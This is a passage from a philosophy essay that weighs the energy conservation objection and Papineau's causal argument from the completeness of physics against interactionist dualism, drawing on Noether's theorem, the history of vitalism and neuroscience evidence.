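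Even if the objection is sound, it rules out only souls that act on bodies, and Leibniz himself still believed in souls that have no effect on bodies. The objection also counts equally against property dualists who think that non-physical experiences cause behaviour.

Modern versions usually concern energy. Daniel Dennett compared dualism in 1991 to a perpetual motion machine, and reported that many people regard the conflict with physics as its "inescapable and fatal flaw". John Searle argued in 2004 that the amount of matter and energy in the universe is constant, and that substance dualism seems to make this law false. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, state the argument more carefully:

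1. If non-physical minds acted on brains, brains would not conserve energy.
2. Brains conserve energy, as a matter of physical necessity.
3. So non-physical minds do not act on brains.

### What the law says

The second premise cannot mean that the energy in a brain stays the same, because blood constantly brings in fuel and carries away heat. Nor is it safe to speak, as Searle does, of the total for the universe, since cosmologists doubt that this total is even well defined. The modern law is local. The energy in any region changes only by the amount that flows across the region's boundary, just as the number of people in a room changes only when people come and go through the doors, if nobody is born or dies there. In symbols,

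∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

where ρ is the density of energy at a point, J is the flow of energy, and ∇·J is the rate at which energy streams away from the point. The equation applies at every point separately, so it could fail at one point and hold at all the others.

Physicists can derive the conservation of energy in a system from the more basic fact that the laws governing the system do not change with time. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem linking conservation laws to symmetries of this kind. By the same theorem, a system conserves momentum if its laws are the same everywhere. Noether also proved the converse, that a system which conserves energy must have laws that do not change with time. The theorem covers theories whose equations follow from the principle of least action, the standard starting point in fundamental physics.

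The laws governing a system can change with time in an ordinary way. When a child pushes a swing, the equation for the swing alone contains a term for the pushes, which is zero except during a push. The swing gains energy without breaking any law of physics, because energy is conserved in a system when nothing outside acts on it.

### A nudge to an ion channel

Suppose now that the outside influence is a soul. Neurons send signals when channels in their membranes open and let ions (charged atoms) pass through. We can treat the gate of one channel as a particle of mass m at position x, moving with velocity v. The surrounding protein and membrane give the gate a stored energy V(x) that depends on its position. The soul pushes the gate with a force F(t) that is zero except for a brief moment. The calculation resembles a simpler one by Pitts, in which the strength of gravity varies with time.

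1. By Newton's second law, m dv/dt = −dV/dx + F(t).
2. The gate's energy is E = ½mv² + V(x).
3. This energy changes at the rate dE/dt = v(m dv/dt + dV/dx).
4. Substituting the first line into the third gives dE/dt = F(t)v.

Before and after the push, F is zero and the gate's energy stays constant. During the push, its energy rises at the rate F(t)v, or falls if the soul pushes against the motion, and nothing else in the physical world loses or gains a matching amount. A real gate also exchanges energy with the molecules around it, but those exchanges balance.

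In an example with invented figures, a push of 4 piconewtons that moves the gate by one nanometre adds 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is less than the average kinetic energy of a water molecule at body temperature. The ions that then rush through the open channel draw on energy already stored across the membrane, so that much larger flow balances exactly. The push does not violate the conditional law, because the law covers only systems that nothing outside acts on, and the push acts on this system from outside.

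The example also counters the philosopher Mario Bunge's 1980 warning that physics, chemistry, biology and economics would collapse if minds could create energy. A small energy surplus in one membrane would not affect measurements elsewhere. Cucu and Pitts add that engineers can carry on as before, assuming that the machines they work on have no souls.

### What the objection assumes

Noether's theorem makes it very hard to deny the argument's first premise, that a non-physical influence on the brain would violate conservation laws. A person's will to raise an arm acts in one brain at one moment, so if it were a non-physical influence, the laws governing the brain would vary with time and place. But the converse theorem makes the second premise, that brains conserve energy, equivalent, or nearly so, to the conclusion that no such influence exists. If a brain conserves energy and momentum at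 every point, any mental influence on it must be the same everywhere and always, which in practice means that there is none. The second premise therefore assumes the point in dispute. Mohrhoff (1997), in *Interactionism, Energy Conservation, and the Violation of Physical Laws*, argues that either the law is true by definition, and interaction does not threaten it, or it depends on the closure of the physical world, which interactionists deny.

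Physicists have confirmed conservation of energy countless times, but most of their tests involved things like steam engines, where dualists never expected souls to act. The results of those tests are about equally probable whether or not souls act on brains, so they give someone undecided about materialism little reason to think that souls don't. Pitts calls such tests a "fatally biased sample" from the dualist's point of view.

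The history of physics gives the critic a better argument. Friction once seemed to destroy energy, until physicists found that the missing energy had turned into heat. Koksvik (2006), in *In Defence of Interactionism*, suggests that discoveries like this one explain why people trust the law so widely. Apparent exceptions have repeatedly turned out not to be exceptions, and the child who pushes the swing loses as much energy as the swing and its surroundings gain. This record gives an undecided person some reason to expect that brains obey the law too. Pitts answers that there are serious arguments for dualism, whereas nobody has an argument for thinking that energy behaves differently on Vanuatu. If he is right, the better those arguments are, the less weight this expectation carries, and it falls well short of the physical necessity in the second premise.

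Edward Averill and B.F. Keating had identified the mistake in 1981, without using Noether's theorem, by separating a weak version of a law from a strong one. The weak version, from a standard mechanics textbook, is that a system's total momentum stays constant if the total external force on it is zero. The strong version adds that whenever a brain's total momentum changes, an external *physical* force must have acted on it. Physicists need only the weak version, and a dualist can accept it, because a soul that pushes on the brain exerts an external force. Only the strong version rules out such a soul, because it requires the force to be physical.

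Koksvik objects that critics are entitled to use that word, since all the evidence for the conservation laws comes from physical systems. Dualists should say instead that the evidence does not extend to systems on which minds act. Koksvik restates the law so that a system conserves energy if no outside influence of any kind acts on it. This is close to the weak version, but a dualist can adopt it without describing the soul's influence as a force.

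Some critics hope to avoid the problem by arguing from the universe as a whole. *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism* (White 2017) reconstructs their reasoning: closed systems conserve energy, the universe is a closed system, and whatever changes a body's motion exchanges energy with it, so nothing non-physical moves bodies. The conclusion does not follow, because the soul might have energy of its own. Critics can repair the argument by adding that the physical world is a closed system, which exchanges no energy with anything else. Barbara Montero noticed that this kind of repair makes the conservation law unnecessary. If moving a body takes an exchange of energy, and the physical world exchanges none with anything outside it, then nothing outside it moves bodies, whether or not energy is conserved. An undecided person has no more reason to grant the added premise than to grant the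 conclusion.

### Replies that keep the total constant

Many dualists have accepted the second premise and tried to show that souls can act without changing the total amount of energy. Cucu and Pitts argue that these attempts all fail, and that the dualists who made them gave up the better answer out of a mistaken respect for physics.

C.D. Broad and, more recently, Uwe Meixner suggested that the mind moves energy around without changing the total. Curt Ducasse proposed that energy vanishing in one place might appear in equal amount somewhere else. Both ideas would satisfy a law about total energy, but the modern law requires energy to be conserved at each point. In Ducasse's scheme, energy would not be conserved where it vanished or where it appeared.

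E.J. Lowe wondered whether the mind might slightly alter a physical constant inside the brain, such as the charge on the electron. Cucu and Pitts test this idea on a simple field φ, a quantity with a value at every place and time, whose behaviour depends on a constant k. If k varies, energy conservation fails at each point by ½φ² times the rate at which k changes with time. Energy is conserved only where k is constant, so the mind could not act in the way Lowe suggests without violating conservation.

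W.D. Hart held that the soul has its own energy, which it can exchange with the brain. Cucu and Pitts ask what change in a belief would offset the kinetic energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second. Without an answer, they say, "energy" has a different meaning when applied to minds. White defends the idea. If a brain's energy rose whenever a certain mental event occurred, while its surroundings lost none, scientists could attribute the increase to the event, much as physicists have sometimes discovered new carriers of energy when energy seemed not to be conserved. That would be a sensible first step, but an amount chosen only to balance the total explains nothing without an independent rule for how much energy a given thought has. Pitts also points out that White has not shown mathematically how a mental influence could vary from moment to moment and still conserve energy.

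White also objects to Averill and Keating that nothing could exert a force without having energy. The ion-channel example shows how something could. Exerting a force on the gate requires only that F(t) appear in the gate's equation. Having energy, in the physicist's sense, requires being governed by an equation of the same kind, and F is not.

Cucu and Pitts recommend rejecting the second premise and accepting that brains do not conserve energy when minds act on them. Martin Knutzen and Christian August Crusius gave this answer in eighteenth-century Germany. Leonhard Euler, who first formulated local conservation laws, also firmly believed that souls act on bodies, and Cucu and Pitts infer that non-conservation did not trouble him.

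### General relativity

Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, seemed to give dualists an easier reply to the objection from energy conservation. Physicists have never agreed on how to define where the energy of a gravitational field is located, and many conclude that the theory has no genuine local law of energy conservation. Mohrhoff and Robin Collins therefore argued that a soul acting on the body would have no such law to violate.

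Pitts (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, using a calculation that does not depend on how one interprets gravitational energy. In earlier theories, physicists can add any outside influence to the equations and work out the result. The equations of general relativity take the same form however one labels places and times, which imposes four extra conditions, the generalised Bianchi identities, on any outside influence.

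In the simplest case, the soul's influence is a single number Ψ at each place and time. The four conditions then require that, at each point, either Ψ does not vary or a further equation holds. Pitts finds that every form this equation could take either restricts matter and gravity unacceptably or prevents Ψ from varying as a mind's influence would. So Ψ must be constant. Since it was zero before there were any minds, it is zero everywhere and always, so the soul has no influence. The same conclusion holds for influences made up of two, three or four such numbers.

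With about five, the obstacle probably disappears, because four can satisfy the four conditions, leaving the fifth free. Pitts calls this counting argument crude and merely plausible. The calculation therefore excludes the simplest models of a soul's influence but not more complicated ones. Unlike the traditional objection, it does not assume its conclusion. An undecided person has good independent reason to accept general relativity, and the theory's equations do not presuppose that souls have no effects.

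Pitts adds that the difficulty should be a bigger problem for atheists than for theists, since God could give souls an influence of the right complexity, while unguided evolution might not. This is guesswork, because nobody knows how a soul would evolve or how many components its influence would have. Atheist and theist dualists can both adopt a model with five or more components, though it would be less simple.

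### What there is to measure

If a soul pushes on matter, energy is not conserved where it acts, so evidence from brains can count for or against it. The physicist Sean Carroll makes a related argument: experimenters have tested the equation that describes electrons very thoroughly at everyday energies, and if souls act on electrons, the equation needs an extra term. Pitts replies that the term could be zero in particle laboratories but not in brains. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the laboratory results settle the matter, but it commits the dualist to predicting that electrons in living brains don't follow the tested equation exactly.

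Measuring a brain's total energy would be a poor way to test the prediction. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a billion nudges a second of the size imagined above would add only 4 trillionths of a watt. Koksvik notes that souls might also remove energy as often as they add it, so that the effects largely cancel. Even then, each push would make an individual channel's gate move differently from how physical forces alone would move it. Cucu and Pitts therefore advise critics to ask whether neuroscience leaves room for a soul to act, rather than try to measure energy, which investigators can only calculate indirectly.

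Some dualists hope that the small unpredictable events allowed by quantum mechanics would hide the soul's effects. Pitts quotes a 1999 study by Wilson that estimated the smallest disturbance a mind would need to cause to open sodium channels or trigger the release of chemical signals between neurons. Wilson found that this disturbance was significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows. If Wilson is right, souls that work in these ways would cause disturbances too large to be attributed to quantum chance.

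There may be an exception. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* argues that a non-physical cause could have physical effects without violating conservation laws if it acted by omission, or by preventing something that would have prevented the effect. For example, a soul might let a movement that the brain had already begun go ahead when it could have stopped it, which would leave no trace. But to stop a movement, it would have to change something in the brain, and that change could be measured like any other.

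## The causal argument and the evidence that physics is complete

If physics is causally complete, every brain event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, which leaves nothing for a soul to do there. Many philosophers who argue against non-physical minds now rely on this thesis instead of the conservation of energy. To answer the charge of circularity, they have to support it without assuming that minds are physical.

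### Papineau's argument

The British philosopher David Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, set out the best-known argument of this kind. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Conscious events have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of conscious events are not always overdetermined.
4. So conscious events are physical events.

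Suppose you decide to lift your arm and it goes up. Your decision caused the movement, but the movement also has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the firing of certain neurons. If the decision and the firing were separate events, each sufficient, the case would be like that of a man struck by a bullet and lightning at the same instant, when either alone would have killed him. But nobody thinks your arm would have gone up anyway if you had not decided to lift it. Papineau concludes that the decision and the firing are in some sense the same cause. If deciding happens in the body, then it is not done by an immaterial thing.

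Quantum mechanics does not undermine the causal argument. In Papineau's sense, a physical cause is sufficient if it fixes the chances of its effect, even when the outcome is random. A soul that affected physical events would have to change those chances, so this form of completeness still excludes it.

None of the premises is about what minds are made of. Interactionists insist that conscious events have physical effects, and most other people take it for granted that thirst makes them go to the fridge. The premise about overdetermination seems modest. Whether an undecided person is persuaded will therefore depend mostly on the completeness of physics, which people who reject materialism can also accept. Frank Jackson, for example, argued in 1982 that experience is not physical but has no effects on the physical world, a view that is compatible with completeness.

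Papineau's premise that the effects of conscious events are not always overdetermined leaves a small gap. *Papineau's Causal Argument for Materialism is Invalid* (2011), a blog post, describes a case in which the taste of a dirty papaya is a brain state and every other experience is non-physical. The effects of experience would then be overdetermined nearly always, but not always, so all three premises could be true and materialism false. The premise should instead say that no kind of conscious event regularly has overdetermined effects. This claim is stronger, but it is the one Papineau's example supports, because it seems absurd that the effects of decisions should have a redundant second cause every time.

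Lewis and Armstrong argued earlier that pain is whatever plays the pain role and that a brain state plays it. Their argument also depends on the completeness of physics. A dualist can ask how anyone knows that the brain state plays the role, rather than a state of the soul that accompanies it. The answer is that if physics is complete, the physical effects in question have sufficient physical causes.

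Lycan complains that this definition of pain nearly begs the question. Keith Campbell and others objected instead that a contraption of beer cans could have a state that plays the pain role, although nothing in it hurts. Papineau's premise requires only that conscious events cause something physical. A person can accept this whatever they think the word "pain" means, so Lycan's complaint doesn't apply to the premise.

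### Why conservation laws were not enough

Sophie Gibb recounts in *Physical Determinability* (2015) that Papineau first expected completeness to follow from the conservation of energy and momentum. He later realized that these laws don't specify what kinds of energy exist. A special mental force could draw on a store of energy and later replenish it without changing the total. Many late nineteenth-century scientists believed something like this, and the phrase "nervous energy" survives from their view.

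In his 2001 chapter *The Rise of Physicalism*, Papineau therefore gave two arguments that no such force exists. The argument from fundamental forces is that researchers repeatedly reduced forces that once looked special, such as those that hold solids together or make chemicals react, to a few basic forces that conserve energy. Any mental force would probably reduce to these as well. The argument from physiology is that if special forces operated in living bodies, physiologists should have seen some sign of them, but a century of detailed work uncovered only forces that also act outside living things.

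Both arguments are inductive, so they can make completeness probable but not certain. Much of the evidence for the argument from fundamental forces comes from lifeless matter, a weakness it shares with the laboratory tests of energy conservation. The argument from physiology avoids this weakness because it concerns living matter. Its main support is the decline of vitalism, the belief that living things contain a force that lifeless matter lacks.

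### The decline of vitalism

Vitalism was respectable science for a long time. Papineau explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) that Newton's physics dropped the rule that bodies move only by contact but set no new limit on the kinds of force there could be, so early Newtonians could list vital and mental forces alongside magnetism and gravity.

In the middle of the nineteenth century, the conservation of energy became an argument against some of these forces. Hermann von Helmholtz, who did much to establish the law, swore as a student that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in organisms. He objected that vital forces would make perpetual motion possible. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* quotes an explanation of this reasoning by Hans Driesch, himself a vitalist. If a life force could suspend a body's weight for a moment, the body could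 rise to any height without using energy, and its fall could then do useful work.

That objection rules out a life force that comes and goes arbitrarily, but not one that obeys strict laws, storing energy and returning it. There seemed to be good evidence for a force of this second kind. In 1891 Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete larva. He thought no machine could be divided in two and leave two whole machines.

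Biologists later found that each of the two cells contains a full copy of the hereditary material, so each has the instructions for a whole animal. Research on DNA and nerve cells explained one process after another that had been attributed to the life force, and by the middle of the twentieth century few scientists still believed in it. Philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism in the 1950s.

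This history counts against the suggestion that completeness was simply a prejudice. Many scientists accepted special forces in living things while the evidence allowed it, and their successors stopped as ordinary explanations accumulated. Papineau tells this history to support his own argument, and *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, an admiring blog post, notes that his account is brief and in places openly speculative. But the evidence for completeness doesn't depend on why particular people changed their minds.

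Dualists often reply that life and consciousness are different. Vitalists wanted to explain what organisms do, such as growing and healing, and once biologists had explained that, nothing remained for the life force to explain. But an explanation of everything a body does might still leave out how pain feels. This is a good objection to anyone who argues directly from the end of vitalism to a physical account of experience. It does not affect the completeness of physics, which concerns only how matter moves. Papineau instead argues for a physical account of experience by combining completeness with the premise that experience makes matter move.

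### What physiologists could have found

To judge this evidence, we need a meaning for "physical" that makes completeness neither empty nor false. Papineau accepts that today's physics is probably incomplete and that nobody knows what will replace it. He therefore starts from clear cases of physical effects, such as falling stones and the movement of matter in our arms, and defines physics as the science of whatever we need to explain them fully. This makes physics complete by definition, but he still needs evidence for the substantial claim that these explanations don't require mental categories.

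Barbara Montero reaches a similar position in *Varieties of Causal Closure*. She takes the physical to be whatever is not fundamentally mental, and observes that on this definition the general success of science does not support completeness. If minds were a basic feature of the world that moved matter, physicists could add them to their theories and succeed as well as before. Doubting completeness therefore doesn't mean rejecting science. The specific finding that there are no mental forces, however, would support completeness.

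Papineau infers that there are no mental forces from physiologists' failure to find any, but Montero doubts that the inference is safe. We don't believe in ghosts, partly because nobody has found one and partly because we can explain noises at night without them. But someone who walks through an alley only by day has no evidence about whether a cat sleeps there after dark. Physiologists who look only for bodily causes of bodily movements may be in the same position. Montero adds that introspection may reveal mental forces that physiology misses.

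The comparison with the alley is too generous to the dualist. Any push that a soul gave to an ion channel would have a physical effect, which physiologists could notice without looking for souls, just as astronomers can infer an unseen planet from the path of a visible one. Introspection cannot supply the missing evidence either, because a person who feels that a decision moved their arm does not feel whether the decision was a brain event.

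The more likely physiologists were to find such a mark, the stronger the evidence from their failure to find it. Suppose that if souls did act on brains, researchers would have had a 90% chance of noticing by now. Their failure to notice is then ten times as probable if no soul acts on brains as it is if one does. If their chance of noticing was only 20%, the likelihood ratio is just 1.25, and their failure is very weak evidence.

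The true figure is hard to estimate. Researchers have studied individual ion channels mostly in isolated cells and slices of tissue, where dualists would not expect a soul to act. Nobody can follow every channel in a person making a decision. But Papineau points out that if minds filled gaps in the physical causes of behaviour, physicists would not need expensive accelerators to produce anomalies, since they could find plenty inside people's heads. If souls direct all our voluntary actions, they must intervene constantly in billions of brains, so the anomalies should be common, even if each one is small.

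Alin Cucu argues in *Turning the Tables* (2023) that a complete physical explanation of a voluntary action would have to explain why the neurons that start it begin to fire faster. He found no research aimed specifically at this question, so he reviewed the known ways of exciting neurons and concluded that none could plausibly start a voluntary action while conserving energy. Since dualists of his kind predict that energy is not conserved at that point, he thinks the evidence favours interaction.

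The complaint about missing research is fair, and the gap makes it less likely that physiologists would have noticed a soul. Cucu's positive conclusion, that the start of a voluntary action needs something more than physical causes, is much weaker. Neurons speed up and slow down in response to other neurons, and some fire without any input even in isolated tissue, where no one is making a decision. To support the conclusion, Cucu would need a measured change in firing that exceeds what the cell's inputs and chemistry can produce. We would also expect the start of an action to be unexplained if its physical causes were numerous and hard to record.

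### Ways for a mind to act unnoticed

Gibb argues that Papineau's case for completeness has a gap even if there are no mental forces or mental energy. In principle, a mind might redistribute energy already in the brain, or it might help determine what happens without affecting energy at all. Papineau needs a premise to rule out each possibility. Local conservation of energy leaves little room for the first, and Gibb develops the second.

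Gibb proposes that mental events are double preventers, events that prevent something from preventing an effect. The standard example is an escort pilot who shoots down an enemy fighter that was about to shoot down a bomber. The bomber then destroys its target. The escort pilot never fired at the target and transferred no energy to it, but the target would have survived without the pilot. Gibb holds that mental events likewise enable physical causes to produce bodily movements, without themselves causing those movements.

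*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses the same idea to show that completeness does not follow from the truths of physics. Its example is a world with two non-physical stuffs. One, ectoplasm, would stop a rolling billiard ball, and the other always blocks the ectoplasm. The balls move exactly as ours do, and every physical law holds. But the ball would not have reached the pocket if the second stuff had not blocked the ectoplasm, so one cause of its getting there is non-physical.

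This is a sound objection to anyone who claims to deduce completeness from physics. It gives an undecided person almost no reason to doubt completeness, since nothing suggests that the world contains two hidden substances that always cancel out. But we dismiss such substances on grounds of parsimony, and no experiment could rule them out. The proposal that a mind holds back a physical process in the brain is more serious, but physiologists could in principle measure that interference like any other.

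E.J. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, argues that materialists cannot state the completeness of physics in a way that is both strong enough to defeat dualism and weak enough to be supported by evidence. One version holds that no physical effect has a non-physical cause. Together with the premise that conscious events have physical effects, this entails that those conscious events are physical, without any premise about overdetermination. An interactionist accepts that premise but would have no reason to accept this version of completeness, so Lowe is right that it begs the question.

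The usual version, that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, has the opposite fault. Suppose brain activity causes a non-physical decision, which then causes an arm to move. The brain activity is sufficient for the movement, because it produces the movement through the decision. The movement is not overdetermined, because it would not have happened without the decision. So all the premises are true, but the decision is not physical. Lowe describes a view of this kind, emergent dualism, on which matter existed first, non-physical minds arose from it, and those minds now affect it.

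Materialists can close this gap by requiring that every link in the chain be physical. Lowe replies that this requirement goes beyond the evidence. Knowing that a brain event is sufficient for a movement 100 milliseconds later does not establish that another sufficient physical cause exists 90 milliseconds before the movement, when the mental event might occur.

That is true of what this one piece of knowledge entails, but researchers have other evidence. They know in detail how signals travel along nerves and cross between cells, and the steps they have traced are physical. If a non-physical decision were a necessary step, the physical state of the brain at that moment would not be enough to produce what came next. Emergent dualists therefore predict a break in the physical sequence, so the physiological evidence counts against their view as much as it does against Descartes's.

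Lowe has a subtler proposal, in which the mind is not a link in the causal chain. Perhaps only physical events immediately cause physical events, but a mental event brings it about that certain neural events cause a certain movement. This is meant to explain why many separate chains of neural events converge on a single movement, which looks like a coincidence. If the wind blows a slate off a roof and it kills a man walking beneath, his death is a coincidence, but not if a jealous neighbour rigged a tripwire to bring the slate down. Lowe suggests that a mental event may similarly connect the neural chains.

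Neural chains are rarely separate in the way that a man's walk and a gust of wind are. Neurons are densely connected, and learning adjusts their connections so that they work together, so there are many physical candidates for Lowe's connecting factor. Also, if the same neural events would have had a different effect without the mental event, then the physical state of the brain does not determine what happens next or even its chances. Lowe can answer that some causes do not operate by laws, but what physiologists have learned about neurons suggests that neural causes do.

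### Causes and microphysics

A different worry, which Bertrand Russell raised in 1913, is that physics might not contain any causes. If it doesn't, it could hardly be causally complete. Causes normally come before their effects, but the basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time. They also relate whole regions of space and time, and do not single out one event as the cause of another. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* gives the example of John F. Kennedy's death in 1963. In the terms of fundamental physics, Lee Harvey Oswald's shot is no more its cause than the publication of a philosophy paper in 1951.

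Alyssa Ney raised this difficulty for Papineau's evidence, which consists largely of microphysical causal explanations. If there are no microphysical causes, there are no such explanations to generalise from. She suggested that this gives us a reason to believe in microphysical causes after all. Papineau cannot easily agree, because he has come to think of causation as a large-scale phenomenon.

Matthew Haug (2019), in *No microphysical causation? no problem*, replies that completeness has two components, only one of which concerns causes. Together, he argues, they can support an inductive argument for physicalism even if there are no causes at the smallest scale. Papineau argues similarly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Earlier physical states, together with physical laws, determine later physical states or their chances, whether or not we call the earlier states causes. A soul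 that made an independent difference to those chances would violate this principle too.

This reply works against acting souls because they are supposed to affect how matter moves. But anyone who wants to establish physicalism about everything must also show that large-scale causation is itself physical, and a causal argument can't show that. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* suggests that physicalists would have to appeal to simplicity, and that if simplicity is good enough for causation, it should be good enough for minds too, which would make the causal argument unnecessary. Someone who argues only against souls, though, doesn't need a theory of causation, only the premise that physical states determine what happens next.

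### Does the evidence support completeness directly?

In *Explaining Causal Closure* (2015), Justin Tiehen, himself a physicalist, makes a charge close to the one critics usually make. He uses the example of the Kansas City Royals, an American baseball team that did not win the 2003 World Series. Since they didn't win, every event with a cause has a cause other than the 2003 champion Royals. This could serve as the completeness premise in an argument that the Royals were not the champions. The other premises would be that the 2003 champions had effects and that those effects did not have redundant causes. All the premises are true, but the argument is useless, because we know that the champion Royals caused nothing only by already knowing that there weren't any.

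Tiehen thinks reductive physicalists should say the same about souls. In their view, the physical world is complete only because nothing non-physical exists. If there were non-physical minds, they would move bodies and physics would not be complete. Evidence of physical causes therefore supports the claim that everything is physical, and completeness follows from that. Melnyk had argued that we can establish completeness without assuming physicalism, by finding that various physical effects have sufficient physical causes and then generalising to all physical effects. Tiehen answers that we can generalise only if we think completeness would have held even if there had been non-physical minds, and that a reductive physicalist has no reason to think so.

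Tiehen denies that this makes the causal argument beg the question. He compares the case to a video of the 2003 World Series, which would convince someone who had no view about the winner. He objects instead that someone convinced this way would no longer need the causal argument. He replaces it with an inference to the best explanation. If non-physical minds moved bodies, we would expect to find physical events without sufficient physical causes. Researchers have found no clear case, so physicalism explains the evidence better.

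Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, defends the causal argument against Tiehen, maintaining that it is empirical, not circular. Whether Ney or Tiehen is right, the evidence from physiology makes souls that act on the body less probable without presupposing that there are none. An undecided person can treat the lack of any sign of interference in brains as evidence before settling what explains it.

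The dispute matters more for experience. Suppose we became convinced that pain is not physical. Papineau thinks we would have to conclude that pain has no effects, because we would still have good reason to believe in completeness. Tiehen thinks we would lose our reason to believe in completeness and could go back to thinking that pain makes people wince. We should look at the evidence again before choosing between them. Most of the evidence against interference would remain, because the nerve cells that physiologists have studied would behave no differently after the discovery.

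### Minds with no effects, or redundant ones

Dualists can accept completeness and still reject Papineau's conclusion. Epiphenomenalists hold that brain events cause experiences but that experiences cause nothing physical. Papineau thinks that this conflicts with most of what we believe about people, because it means that thirst never makes anyone drink. But he does not accept every argument against it. One such argument has two premises:

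1. Physically identical people in identical surroundings would do the same things, or have the same chances of doing them.
2. Two people who differ mentally must be capable of differing in their physical effects.

It follows that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Epiphenomenalists agree that this holds under the actual laws tying experiences to brains, but think those laws could have been different. Papineau says that anyone who extends the second premise to worlds with other laws would "blatantly beg the question". He prefers the causal argument because there are serious drawbacks to denying that experience has effects, but no obvious ones to denying the extended premise.

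Epiphenomenalism would not satisfy most believers in souls, because they want a soul that acts. A soul without effects would feel the person's pains and perhaps survive their death, but it would never make them lift a hand, keep a promise or say a prayer aloud. Leibniz's souls, whose states match the body's without affecting it, would not satisfy these believers either.

Overdetermination lets the soul act without any break in the physical sequence. Some philosophers, including D.H. Mellor, have defended such a view of the mind. A dualist need not accept that your arm would have gone up without your decision. If laws tie decisions to brain events, then without the decision the brain event would not have happened either, and your arm would have stayed down. The comparison with the bullet and the lightning therefore does not refute this kind of dualist.

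But two causes can be linked in this way and still overdetermine their effect. In an example Lowe quotes from Christopher Peacocke, pressing a button lights a bonfire electrically and also signals a friend to put a match to the wood. The friend would not have struck the match if you had not pressed the button, but either the button or the match was enough to light the fire. If every movement we make is like this, one of its causes is always unnecessary.

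Tiehen objects to an unnecessary cause because we could have no evidence for it. Two bullets leave two wounds, so we can have a reason to believe in both, but a soul and a brain that both raise an arm leave only one set of traces. If the brain event already explains the movement, adding the soul explains nothing more. Papineau says that no other effects in nature always have two independent causes, and that general principles of theory choice count against such cases.

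The critic's question about parsimony, whether other things are equal, has different answers for souls and for experiences. Nobody observes a soul in addition to the thoughts and feelings it is supposed to have. People posit the soul to explain something, so if it is redundant, an undecided person can object to positing it without assuming that pain is physical. We already know that we have experiences, so we don't posit them as explanations. The redundancy of a non-physical pain is no reason to deny that there is pain, and whether the pain is physical is the point in dispute. Parsimony can support an identity between pain and a brain event only if the identity is otherwise credible.

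The physiological evidence can count against non-physical minds that make an independent difference to movement, but it doesn't help to decide between the other views. Suppose that a person gives 40% to the view that conscious events are physical, 40% to the view that non-physical minds make an independent difference to movement, 10% to the view that experiences are non-physical and have no effects, and 10% to overdetermination. If the failure to find interference is one-fifth as probable on the second view as on each of the others, the second view falls to about 12%, the physical view rises to about 59%, and the other two rise to about 15% each. The physical view is still four times as probable as the view that experiences have no effects. To change that ratio, the person needs some other reason, such as the apparent fact that thirst makes people drink.

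### How strong a conclusion follows

The evidence most directly supports the claim that no soul makes an independent difference to how people's bodies move. This claim follows from the principle that physical states fix later physical states, or their chances, without any premise about overdetermination or about what experience is. The evidence is inductive, and its weakest point is that few detailed measurements have been made during voluntary action. An undecided person has good reason to think the claim probable. If our decisions make a difference to how our bodies move, as we ordinarily believe, the claim also implies that an immaterial soul does not make those decisions.

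Physiology alone cannot show that there are no non-physical properties, because it does not exclude epiphenomenal or redundant experiences. Property dualists who say that experience has no effects can accept everything Papineau says about nerve cells, and they are no more committed to souls than he is.

Russellian monists have another way to reconcile experience with the completeness of physics. Physics describes what matter does, such as how an electron repels other electrons, and they suggest that consciousness belongs to whatever underlies this behaviour. If they are right, experience has effects because it is part of the nature of physical causes. Philosophers disagree about whether this view is a form of physicalism, but it does not require souls.

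To establish reductive materialism, the causal argument needs a further premise, that only a strictly physical property can bring about a physical effect. Pain has physical effects, so being in pain would then have to be identical with a physical property. In his 1993 book, Papineau takes a less strict view of causation, on which a mental state also causes whatever the physical state that fixes it causes. The causal argument then supports only the conclusion that the physical fixes the mental in every possible world, including worlds with different laws of nature. Like most physicalists, Papineau thought that a state such as worry can have many physical bases, so he argued against dualism while rejecting type identity for such states. By 2002 he was defending the stronger conclusion that mental events are identical with physical ones.

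Jaegwon Kim objects that the generous view brings overdetermination back. If being worried is not identical with any physical property, then a worried person's pacing has both a mental cause and a separate physical one, which is the duplication the causal argument was supposed to rule out. Defenders of the generous view answer that a mental state is not an addition to the physical state that fixes it, the way a soul would be an addition to a brain.

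Some of them go further and say that the mental state is the better candidate for the cause. A pigeon that pecks at anything red will peck at a crimson tile because it is red, not because it is crimson. Similarly, if you would have waved at a taxi whichever brain state had embodied your wish for one, the wish may be what caused the wave. Since the wave would then have a mental cause instead of a physical one, these philosophers have to restate completeness as the claim that physical states determine what happens. If Kim is right, the causal argument leads to type identity or something close to it, and if his opponents are right, it does not. Neither view makes room for a soul that acts on the body, because both sides agree that the physical state of the brain already determines whether the arm goes up.

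## What brain damage, stimulation and imaging show

The evidence that physics is complete concerns how matter moves in living bodies. Brain research bears on souls more directly, because injuries, drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain change what people think, feel and care about. If an immaterial thing does a person's thinking, it isn't obvious why brain damage should impair that thinking so badly.

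In a letter to *Science*, *Neuroscience and the Soul* (2009), the neuroscientist Martha Farah and the Christian philosopher Nancey Murphy granted that believers can accept discoveries about colour vision or walking by crediting those abilities to the body. But neuroscientists, they wrote, were beginning to uncover the mechanisms of personality, love, morality and spirituality. Imaging had shown that these traits have correlates in the brain. Because drugs, electrical stimulation and local damage also alter the traits, Farah and Murphy concluded that the brain processes are their "physical bases". They asked "why have a ghost at all?" if all of this belongs to the machine.

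Interventions are better evidence than correlations that the brain contributes to thinking. If a soul did all the thinking and merely left traces in the brain, a scanner would still find correlations, but changing the brain would not change the thinking. Changing the brain does change the thinking, so the brain must contribute something. The phrase "physical bases" implies more than that, because a thing can be necessary for an activity without performing it, just as a broken piano spoils a recital even though the pianist is the one performing.

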